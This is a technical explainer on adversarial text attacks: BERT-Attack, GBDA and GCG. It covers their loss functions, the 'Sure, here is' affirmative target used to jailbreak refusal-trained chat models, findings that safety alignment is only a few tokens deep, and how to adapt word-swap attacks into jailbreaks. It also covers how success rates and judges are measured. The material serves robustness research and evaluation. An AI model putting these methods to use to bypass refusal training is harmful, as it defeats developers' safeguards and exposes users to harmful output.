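# BERT-Attack, GBDA and GCG: Logit-Guided Attacks on Aligned Language Models

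## What these attacks optimise and how success is measured

BERT-Attack (2020), GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack, 2021) and GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023) are methods for changing a language model's input text so that its output changes in a way the attacker has chosen. BERT-Attack and GBDA were originally designed to mislead classifiers, models that sort texts into a few categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. GCG is designed to make chat models answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse. All three are logit-guided, meaning they choose edits by their effect on the scores the model computes for its possible outputs.

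These methods belong to a longer line of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often only slightly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find small changes to an input that flip a neural network's prediction, and most later attacks build on that idea.

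### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum (Calvin University, *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*).

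Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model is about to begin its reply to a request for a poem. The logits are 1 for "Sure", 3 for "Sorry" and 0 for "Well". Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. If changing one word in the request makes the logits 2, 2 and 0, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.114 to 0.468, the same as "Sorry", and "Well" has 0.063. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all three would not change the probabilities.

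A classifier works the same way, with labels in place of tokens. Its prediction is the label with the largest logit.

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue almost anything, including harmful requests. Developers therefore train it further on example replies and on human preferences between replies, which makes it much more likely to refuse harmful requests. The literature calls the result an aligned model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, acknowledges that this is a narrow sense of "aligned". A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a harmful request.

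### The loss

An attack needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its aim. This number is the loss. For classifiers, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, the GBDA paper, use a margin loss. With $\phi_k(x)$ for the logit of label $k$ and $y$ for the correct label, it is

$$\ell(x, y) = \max\left(\phi_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k(x) + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

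The loss reaches zero once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by at least $\kappa$. For example, if a favourable review has logits of 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", and $\kappa$ is 1, the loss is 3. If an edit changes the logits to 1 and 2.5, the loss falls to zero and the classifier labels the review negative.

A chat model has no label to flip, and a great many different replies would count as compliance. Zou and colleagues considered using one complete reply as the target and rejected it, because it prescribes a single answer where many would do and ties the attack to a single request. They target only the opening of a compliant reply: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. This is the affirmative target. If the input is $x_{1:n}$ and the target is the $H$ tokens $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$, the loss is the negative log-probability of the target:

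$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose the target is the two tokens "Sure thing", in reply to the request for a poem. Before the edit, "Sure" has a probability of 0.114. If "thing" has a probability of 0.5 once "Sure" is in place, the whole target has a probability of 0.057, and the loss is 2.17 + 0.69 = 2.86. The edit raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.468, and if the probability of "thing" stays the same, the loss drops to 0.76 + 0.69 = 1.45. Because the attacker knows every target token in advance, they can compute all the terms of the sum in a single pass through the model, without generating a reply.

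Refusal training seems to mostly change the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, so an attack that gets the model to start a harmful answer has to do much less to get the rest. The most direct evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Meta's aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the version without refusal training to begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to aligned models that had almost never produced harmful content, and given enough of those tokens, the models did so more than half the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) gathers later findings to the same effect. The weakness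 seems to come from how developers have trained refusals rather than from language models as such. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start badly and then turn back to a refusal, and it resisted several of these attacks better.

The affirmative target is a proxy for what the attacker wants, so an optimiser can reach it without producing anything useful to the attacker. Zou and colleagues note that if the target were only the word "Sure", the search might settle on text telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. To guard against this, they restate the request in the target.

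### Searching over discrete text

The attacker can usually edit only part of the input. In a chat system the user's message sits between the developer's standing instructions and a marker that tells the model to start its reply, and the user can touch neither. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, point out that this makes an attack much harder, because the tokens right before the reply are the easiest place from which to steer it. Write $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of positions open to change and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary. The problem common to these attacks is then

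$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

with the margin loss taking the place of $\mathcal{L}$ when the target is a classifier. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 free positions there are about $10^{90}$ candidate strings. Even the 640,000 or so that differ from the current string in a single token are too many to run through the model at every step.

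Attacks on images avoid this difficulty. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it changes fastest), take a small step downhill and repeat. Every step produces a valid image. Language models convert tokens into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the loss has a gradient with respect to these too, but a small step lands between tokens. For example, if each embedding were a single number, with "cat" at 1.0 and "dog" at 2.0, the gradient at "cat" might show that larger values lower the loss. A small step would lead to 1.1, which matches no token. Rounding would give "cat" again, and an attacker who jumped to "dog" would have to assume that the slope at 1.0 still holds at 2.0.

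Meaning is the other obstacle. People generally do not notice a small numerical change to an image, but nothing similar holds for text. Guo and colleagues give the example that inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues measured how much harder it was to attack models through text than through images. They tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce short toxic phrases, using 30 adversarial tokens. GBDA succeeded in 0 to 1% of cases and another text attack, ARCA, in 6 to 8%. Adversarial images succeeded in 100% of cases against models that accept pictures, though the comparison favours images somewhat because the experiment put practically no limit on how far the picture could change. They also tested the text attacks on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, using cases where brute force had already found a working input.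 GBDA solved 3.1% of these and ARCA 11.1%. Since both attacks missed solutions known to exist, their failures on Vicuna do not prove that the model was robust. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) later found that one optimised image was also more effective than text-only prompts.

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for attacks on text models, splits an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits and a search method that chooses among them. The loss sets the goal, but the attacker must also decide which tokens may change, how to rank the possible changes and how to keep the text natural. BERT-Attack and GBDA rewrite the input itself, whereas GCG edits only an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens appended to the request. To rank edits, BERT-Attack compares the model's output scores,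 while GBDA and GCG also use gradients. Naturalness matters a good deal in an attack on a classifier, because if an edit changes what a human reader would answer, the classifier may be right to change its answer too. GCG's loss does not include a term for naturalness.

The usual measure of naturalness is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

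$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. If it gives each token a probability of 0.001, as it might for a jumble, the perplexity is 1,000, the same as for a random choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position. GBDA penalises the same negative log-probability, without the averaging, to keep its text fluent. Some defenders use perplexity to filter out suspicious inputs. The formula needs a model that predicts text from left to right, so it does not suit BERT, which fills in hidden words from the context on both sides. Perplexity also does not measure meaning. "The film was not good" is as fluent as "the film was good", so attacks that must preserve meaning need a separate measure of similarity.

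### What the attacker can see

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. In jailbreak research, the term usually means only access to the model's weights, and hence to its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST calls a black-box attack score-based if the system returns logits or confidence scores, and decision-based if it returns only the final label. BERT-Attack is score-based. GBDA and GCG need white-box access to the model they optimise on, but not necessarily to the model they finally attack.

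An attacker can optimise an input on one model and then use it on another, which is called transfer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, where the two models are the same, from transfer attacks, where they differ. Transfer lets an attacker use a white-box method against a black-box model, and NIST observes that this makes models with public weights a feasible route to attacking closed ones.

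### Counting successes

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the predicted label from correct to incorrect while preserving the text's meaning. The logits show whether the label changed. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model's reply does what the attacker asked, which can't be determined from the logits, so a judge has to assess the reply and mark it as a success or a failure. The judge may be a fixed rule, a person or another model.

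A reply that contains no refusal may still be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that several celebrated jailbreaks mostly drew vague or incoherent answers. Their own judge computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two marks run from 0 to 1. A willing but empty reply scores 0, the same as a refusal. The choice of judge can decide the result: Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, report one attack, translation into little-used languages, that succeeded 96.0% of the time by a keyword check for refusals and 2.7% by a model applying Souly and colleagues' criteria.

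The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests for which the judge records a success. With $n$ requests, up to $K$ replies to each, and $J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1$ when the judge accepts reply $t$ to request $i$, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \leq K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

A request counts as a success if any one of the replies to it succeeds. If each reply succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time per reply reaches about 60% with 90 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave GCG one reply per request and a competing method 392. GCG scored 31% on Llama 2 13B Chat, while the competing method, which only varied the sampling settings, scored 89%.

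*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the share of individual replies that violate its rules, rather than counting by request. It compares that share with the rate for the same requests without an attack, since a model may answer some of them anyway.

A judge's mistakes also enter the ASR. For one reply per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give its expected value as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

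Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. If an attack truly works on 5% of requests and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the expected ASR is 23.5%, nearly five times the true rate. False positives inflate the ASR of weak attacks the most, because almost all their replies are failures. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that suffixes of meaningless tokens, the kind GCG tends to produce, also raise the FPR by confusing the model into giving replies that look compliant but contain nothing useful.

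## BERT-Attack: swapping words to mislead a classifier

BERT-Attack takes a text that a classifier labels correctly and replaces words one at a time until the label changes. The attacker needs the classifier's logits for each version of the text, but not its weights or gradients. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) built the method on BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. The main targets were also BERT models, trained further to classify texts.

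*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the direct predecessor of BERT-Attack. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, measures how far the correct label's score falls, and then tries to replace the most influential words first. The replacements come from a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) in which synonyms are close together and antonyms far apart. For each word, TextFooler takes up to 50 near neighbours and discards those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence too much. It measures that change with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors so that a program can compare them.

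Li and colleagues kept the ranking but replaced most of the rest of the method. They objected that a word's list of neighbours stays the same whatever the surrounding sentence. "Bank" has the same neighbours in a story about a river as in one about a loan, whereas BERT's suggestions depend on the context.

### Ranking the words

The attack first gives every word an importance score:

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

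Here $o_y(S)$ is the target's logit for the correct label $y$ on the text $S$, and $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the same text with word $i$ replaced by BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word. A high score means the classifier relies on that word for its answer. The attack sorts the words by score and keeps only a fixed top percentage, to limit the number of changes.

This takes one query to the target per word. An attacker with white-box access could avoid these queries by using gradients to find the words that matter. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) built a version of TextFooler for Twitter posts that works this way.

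Li and colleagues tested the ranking on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Starting from the most important word, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% and changed 8.8% of the words. A random order cut accuracy to 20.2% and changed 12.2% of the words, and starting from the least important word cut it to 27.2% and changed 15.0%. The ranking helps, but even the reverse order fools the classifier most of the time, so much of the attack's power must come from the substitutes. The attacked sentences averaged only 11 words, which probably made the order matter less.

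### Choosing the substitutes

BERT processes the text once and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position. The attack takes the $K$ most probable tokens at each position as candidates. Later tests of the method used $K = 48$.

BERT normally predicts words hidden by a mask token, but BERT-Attack gives it the text unmasked. Li and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well. Leaving "cat" in place keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. Using unmasked text also takes less compute, because a single pass gives candidates for every position, while masking would take a new pass for each word.

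The attack then removes stop words, such as "the", from the candidates. In sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms using a dictionary, because "good" and "bad" fit the same contexts and BERT does not distinguish them. It tries the remaining candidates in the text one at a time and stops as soon as the target's label changes. If no candidate changes the label, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's logit the most and moves to the next word in the ranking. Earlier replacements stay in place, so their effects add up.

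Rare words need another step because BERT splits them into pieces, and each piece has its own $K$ candidates. A word of $t$ pieces therefore has $K^t$ possible replacements, which at $K = 48$ is 2,304 for two pieces and 110,592 for three. The attack joins each combination back together, scores its plausibility with BERT and keeps the best $K$. (Li and colleagues call this score perplexity, but it differs from the left-to-right quantity defined earlier, which BERT cannot compute.) When Li and colleagues skipped words that BERT splits, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

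### A film review

One published example is a hostile review of a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey*. The reviewer asks why the film alters so many facts, and whether the aim was to make the story more "horrible". The classifier correctly labels the review negative, but labels it positive after the attack changes "story" to "plot".

Suppose the classifier gives the review invented logits of 2.0 for "negative" and 1.4 for "positive". Masking "story" lowers the "negative" logit to 1.2, so the word's importance score is 0.8. Masking "novel" lowers it only to 1.9, a score of 0.1, so "story" ranks higher. BERT's candidates to replace "story" include "tale" and "plot". With "tale", the logits are 1.8 and 1.5, and the label stays negative. With "plot", they are 1.3 and 1.6, so the label changes to positive and the attack stops.

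This is a good swap because few readers would notice it and the reviewer's opinion does not depend on it. Li and colleagues' other examples are less convincing. In a favourable review, "highly recommend" becomes "inordinately recommend", which is closer to "recommend too much". In a pair from MNLI, "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", which is a different claim.

### Results

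Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts for each task. The table gives their results on four classification datasets: fake news articles, Yelp reviews of businesses, IMDB film reviews and AG News, which contains short news items on four topics. The TextFooler figures are from the same comparison.

| | Fake news | Yelp | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 885 | 157 | 215 | 43 |
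| Accuracy before attack | 97.8% | 95.6% | 90.9% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Accuracy after TextFooler | 19.3% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Words changed, BERT-Attack | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 15.4% |
| Words changed, TextFooler | 11.7% | 12.8% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
| Queries per text, BERT-Attack | 1,558 | 273 | 454 | 213 |
| Queries per text, TextFooler | 4,403 | 743 | 1,134 | 357 |

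Of the texts the classifier originally labeled correctly, BERT-Attack caused it to mislabel about 95% on Yelp, 87% on IMDB and 89% on AG News. It changed roughly six to ten words per text on all four datasets, so the share of words changed depends mostly on the length of the text. BERT-Attack lowers the classifier's accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does, but it is much more efficient. It needed fewer than half as many queries on three of the four datasets, and on IMDB it took 16 seconds per review, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

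TextFooler did better in one case. When the attacks changed the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, TextFooler cut accuracy to 4.0% and BERT-Attack cut it to 7.4%. These second sentences average eight words, and Li and colleagues suspect that choosing replacements from context works less well when there is so little context.

The edited texts transferred poorly between film-review classifiers. When Li and colleagues gave texts optimised against one model to another, the second model still classified 71 to 87% correctly. On MNLI, it classified 43 to 60% correctly.

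*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) ran BERT-Attack against three classifiers on five misinformation datasets. Its success rate ranged from 39%, against a RoBERTa model that detects propaganda, to 97%, against an older type of network that detects biased news. With twice as many substitutes and a looser cut-off for accepting them, success against the propaganda detector rose to 46%, but the attack needed more queries and its score for meaning fell slightly.

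Newer classifiers of the same kind are still vulnerable. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, found that TextFooler cut the accuracy of undefended BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models to between 6.6% and 8.6% on short film reviews. They left generative models out of the benchmark because the two they tried, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, were less accurate than BERT even on unaltered texts.

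### Does the meaning survive?

All of these success rates are valid only if the original label is still correct for the edited text. Li and colleagues tested this with human judges, using 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the judges' majority answer matched the original label for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, agreement fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on MNLI to the many words that the two sentences in a pair share, because changing one of these makes the pair hard for people to judge. That may well be right, but the success rate should still leave out edits that change people's answers.

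The BERT-Attack paper also concedes that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. The attack filters out antonyms only in sentiment tasks, so it did not do so for MNLI, where an antonym can turn an implication into a contradiction.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) later argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people may call two sentences with different meanings "similar" if only a few words differ. They instead asked judges whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. On a scale where 4 means "agree", the changes averaged 3.28. One example replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". When they tightened the similarity thresholds until judges did agree on average, and added a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3%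 on Yelp.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, put BERT-Attack itself to a similar test. They showed people 100 of its word swaps in context and asked whether each one preserved the meaning of the passage. The average rating was 2.55 out of 7, and only 7% of the swaps scored above 5, the level of "somewhat agree". An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if all of them pass. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

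$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the chance that a single swap passes. If $q$ is 0.07, an attack with one swap is valid 7% of the time and an attack with two swaps 0.5% of the time. Their estimate for BERT-Attack is below 2%.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, since people are less likely to accept a text with many changes. The estimate could also be too low if good swaps tend to occur together in the same texts. But even if each text had only good swaps or only bad ones, and every text had the same number of swaps, the share would be only 7%.

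The candidates explain a good part of this. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to check BERT's top 30 suggestions for words in news items. When the original word was left visible, the suggestions included on average 0.14 synonyms in the right sense, 0.58 synonyms in some other sense, 1.19 other forms of the same word and 0.09 antonyms. The remaining 28 had none of these relations to the original. Masking the word gave only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, so Li and colleagues were right to leave it visible, though the gain is tiny. Chiang and Lee describe BERT-Attack as masking the word, but it doesn't, so the unmasked figures apply to it. WordNet is a strict standard, and nobody rated how well the other 28 words fit.

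The attack picks whichever of these candidates lowers the correct label's logit the most. This probably favours words that change the meaning, since a faithful synonym should leave the logit roughly unchanged. Hauser and colleagues found some evidence of this in AG News, where 66% of the words that BERT-Attack removed were relatively more frequent in the text's true topic than in any other, compared with only 23% of the words it inserted.

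BERT-Attack is supposed to catch bad swaps by checking sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Chiang and Lee tested this encoder by replacing up to ten words in a news item. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or higher. Almost any swap would therefore pass BERT-Attack's threshold, which they say varies with the dataset but is never above 0.7. The version that Hauser and colleagues tested had a threshold of 0.2.

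When Hauser and colleagues also required a minimum similarity between each new word and the one it replaced, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 49.5% on Yelp. The success rate for edits that keep the meaning is probably even lower, because TextFooler already enforces the same minimum and only 24% of its swaps passed the human test.

An edit can change the meaning of a text without changing its correct label, so these results don't justify the claim, made in the title of Hauser and colleagues' paper, that the classifiers were robust all along. For example, one of TextFooler's edits turns arthritis patients in Singapore into bursitis patients in Malaysia. The facts are now wrong, but the topic is the same, so a classifier that assigns a new topic has made a mistake.

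*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) gives better evidence on whether altered texts are valid, because its human check concerns the label. The benchmark collects altered texts from BERT-Attack and other methods and keeps an example only if at least four of five people give it the original label. After filtering, BERT-Attack's success rate on MNLI fell from 65.0% to 2.6%. Changed labels explain only part of the fall, since the filter also removed texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed and texts that failed to fool two further models. On the surviving examples, together with some that people wrote, the best model tested averaged 60.9%, compared with 92.7% on the ordinary versions of the same tasks. Many of the examples were selected because they fooled similar models, so the gap overstates how often a classifier would fail on ordinary text, but it shows that valid adversarial examples exist.

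Further human evaluations of TextFooler have had mixed results. *AdvExpander* (2020), which presents a rival attack, reports that people gave the original label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs, partly because of swaps such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found TextFooler the best overall of the attacks it compared, and the only one that did not paraphrase Yelp reviews poorly, but the best of these attacks may still fail often. One response has been to have people screen the altered texts. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a project on Tibetan, keeps a text only if every annotator rates its acceptability at 4 or 5.

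### From classifiers to chat models

Researchers have already tested BERT-Attack on chat models, but only as classifiers. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used it, along with other methods, to generate altered texts against three open models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), which proposes a competing attack, repeats an old objection that some of these texts no longer mean what the originals did, so success on them tells us little. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) tested successive versions of large language models on texts from *Adversarial GLUE*, some of which BERT-Attack produced. These tests all check whether a model still gives the correct label, so none of them measures how well BERT-Attack would work as a jailbreak.

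A request that a chat model refuses has no such label, so the attack needs a new score. The natural substitute is the loss on the affirmative target, which gives the importance score

$$I_{w_i} = \mathcal{L}(S) - \mathcal{L}(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

A high score now means that removing the word makes a compliant opening more likely. Chat models generally have no mask token, so the attacker would have to delete the word, as TextFooler does. The attacker would also need the model's token probabilities, which services that return only text don't provide.

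The stopping rule also has to change. There is no label to check, so the attacker has to generate replies during the attack and pass them to a judge.

Preserving the meaning is much harder when the target is a model that refuses requests. Replacing "story" in a film review does no harm because the word has little to do with whether the review is favourable. In a refused request, the most influential word is likely to be the one that names what the user wants. Imagine a model trained to refuse poems about cats. Given "Write a poem about my cat", the ranking would put "cat" first, and BERT might well suggest "dog". The model would then write a poem about a dog. The loss may have fallen, but the user still has no poem about a cat. A judge who saw only the edited request would record a success, so the judge has to compare the reply with the original request.

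A jailbreak fails if it loses the meaning of the request, whereas an attack on a classifier can still cause an error after the meaning has shifted. The criticisms of BERT-Attack's substitutes therefore matter more for jailbreaks than for classifiers, and a check that lets antonyms through would be close to useless. LogitBreak, a later method that applies the idea to jailbreaks, has an explicit constraint to preserve meaning. Jailbreaks are also harder because many requests are a single sentence, and Li and colleagues expected replacement from context to work worst on very short texts.

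## GBDA: gradient descent on a distribution over tokens

GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (some later papers mistakenly write "Directional"), uses gradient descent to adjust every position in the text at once, whereas BERT-Attack swaps words one at a time without using gradients. Because gradient descent cannot move gradually from one token to another, Guo and colleagues apply it to the probability of each vocabulary token appearing at each position. The attack adjusts these probabilities until texts sampled from them tend to fool the classifier, and then samples some.

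### Probabilities in place of tokens

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, GBDA stores a matrix of scores $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. The softmax of row $i$ gives the token probabilities $\pi_i$ for position $i$, and GBDA draws the token at each position independently of the others. If $P_\Theta$ is the resulting distribution over whole texts, the aim is

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_\Theta}\, \ell(z, y)$$

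where $\ell$ is the margin loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts $z$ drawn from $P_\Theta$.

At the start, every score is zero except the original token's, which is 12 or 15. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84% and a score of 15 gives it 99%, so the search begins close to the original text.

Drawing real tokens would block the gradient. A slight change in $\Theta$ usually leaves the drawn token as it was and occasionally replaces it with a different one, so the loss on any one draw is flat with sudden jumps. GBDA avoids this by giving the model mixtures of tokens. In place of a single token's embedding, it supplies a weighted average of all the embeddings:

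$$\mathbf{e}(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j\, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

If one token has all the weight, the average is that token's embedding. An attacker needs white-box access to give the model an averaged embedding, because a service that accepts only text can't take one as input.

### The Gumbel-softmax sample

The mixtures still have to behave like random draws from $P_\Theta$, or the attack would be optimising something unrelated to the texts it will eventually produce. GBDA gets them from the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each score, divides by a temperature $T$ and takes the softmax:

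$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}$$

Each $g_{i,j}$ is $-\log(-\log u)$ for a fresh random number $u$ between 0 and 1. With this noise, the probability that a token has the largest noisy score is exactly its softmax probability. That token gets the most weight, and the temperature controls how much weight the others keep. Since the noise does not depend on $\Theta$, the result changes smoothly with $\Theta$ and has a gradient.

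Suppose one position in a film review has three possible tokens, "story", "plot" and "tale", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the noise is −0.2, 1.1 and 0.3, the noisy scores are 1.8, 2.1 and 0.3, so this draw selects "plot" although "story" has the higher probability.

| | "story" | "plot" | "tale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
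| Score plus noise | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight at $T = 1$ | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Weight at $T = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

If the three embeddings were the single numbers 1, 2 and 4, the model would receive about 1.8 at the higher temperature, which is not the embedding of any word. At the lower temperature it would receive 1.95, which is close to 2, the embedding of "plot". As $T$ approaches zero, the sample approaches a real token.

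The low temperature has a cost, which shows in the gradient. For one position, differentiating the formula above gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Theta_j} = \frac{\tilde{\pi}_j}{T}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{\pi}_j} - \sum_k \tilde{\pi}_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{\pi}_k}\right)$$

The factor in front is the token's own weight divided by the temperature. For "tale" it is about 0.09 at $T = 1$ and about 0.00000015 at $T = 0.1$, so at the low temperature this sample gives almost no information about whether "tale" was a good choice. Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, the code released with the GBDA paper, does not set a temperature, so it uses the library's default of 1.

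### Fluency and similarity

If the loss rewarded only wrong labels, optimizing it could turn the review into nonsense, so GBDA adds two penalties. Both can be computed on mixtures of tokens and are differentiable.

The fluency penalty uses a second model $g$ that predicts text from left to right. For real tokens it is the negative log-probability of the text. For mixtures, each position's log-probabilities count in proportion to the weights:

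$$\mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\tilde{\pi}_i)_j \log p_g(j \mid \tilde{\pi}_1, \dots, \tilde{\pi}_{i-1})$$

The second model must split text into the same tokens as the target does, so for attacks on BERT, Guo and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on Wikipedia text with BERT's vocabulary. The penalty's formula sums over positions, but the code averages over them, which keeps the penalty from growing with the length of the text.

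For the similarity penalty, GBDA uses BERTScore, which compares texts through contextual embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for each token after taking its surroundings into account. For each token of the original, with vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, BERTScore finds the most similar token of the new text, with vector $\mathbf{v}'_j$, and takes a weighted sum of these best matches:

$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j}\, \mathbf{v}_i^{\top} \mathbf{v}'_j$$

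The weights $w_i$ are larger for rarer tokens, so losing "camel" costs more than losing "the". The penalty is $\rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi}) = 1 - R_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x, \tilde{\pi})$. With both penalties added, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi} \sim \tilde{P}_\Theta}\Big[\ell(\mathbf{e}(\tilde{\pi}), y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\, \mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\, \rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi})\Big]$$

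where $\tilde{P}_\Theta$ is the Gumbel-softmax distribution and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. Guo and colleagues estimate the average from 10 samples at a time and take 100 gradient steps.

These constraints are soft, so the attack can violate them, but doing so increases the loss. Guo and colleagues chose $\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}$ between 20 and 200. At 20, a fall of 0.05 in BERTScore adds as much to the total loss as one unit of margin loss, so a change that causes this fall is still favored if it reduces the margin loss by more than one. *TextGrad* (2022), which presents a rival gradient attack, notes that GBDA has no hard limit on the number of edits, while the other attacks in its comparison could change at most 25% of the words. A higher success rate for GBDA may therefore partly reflect greater freedom to edit.

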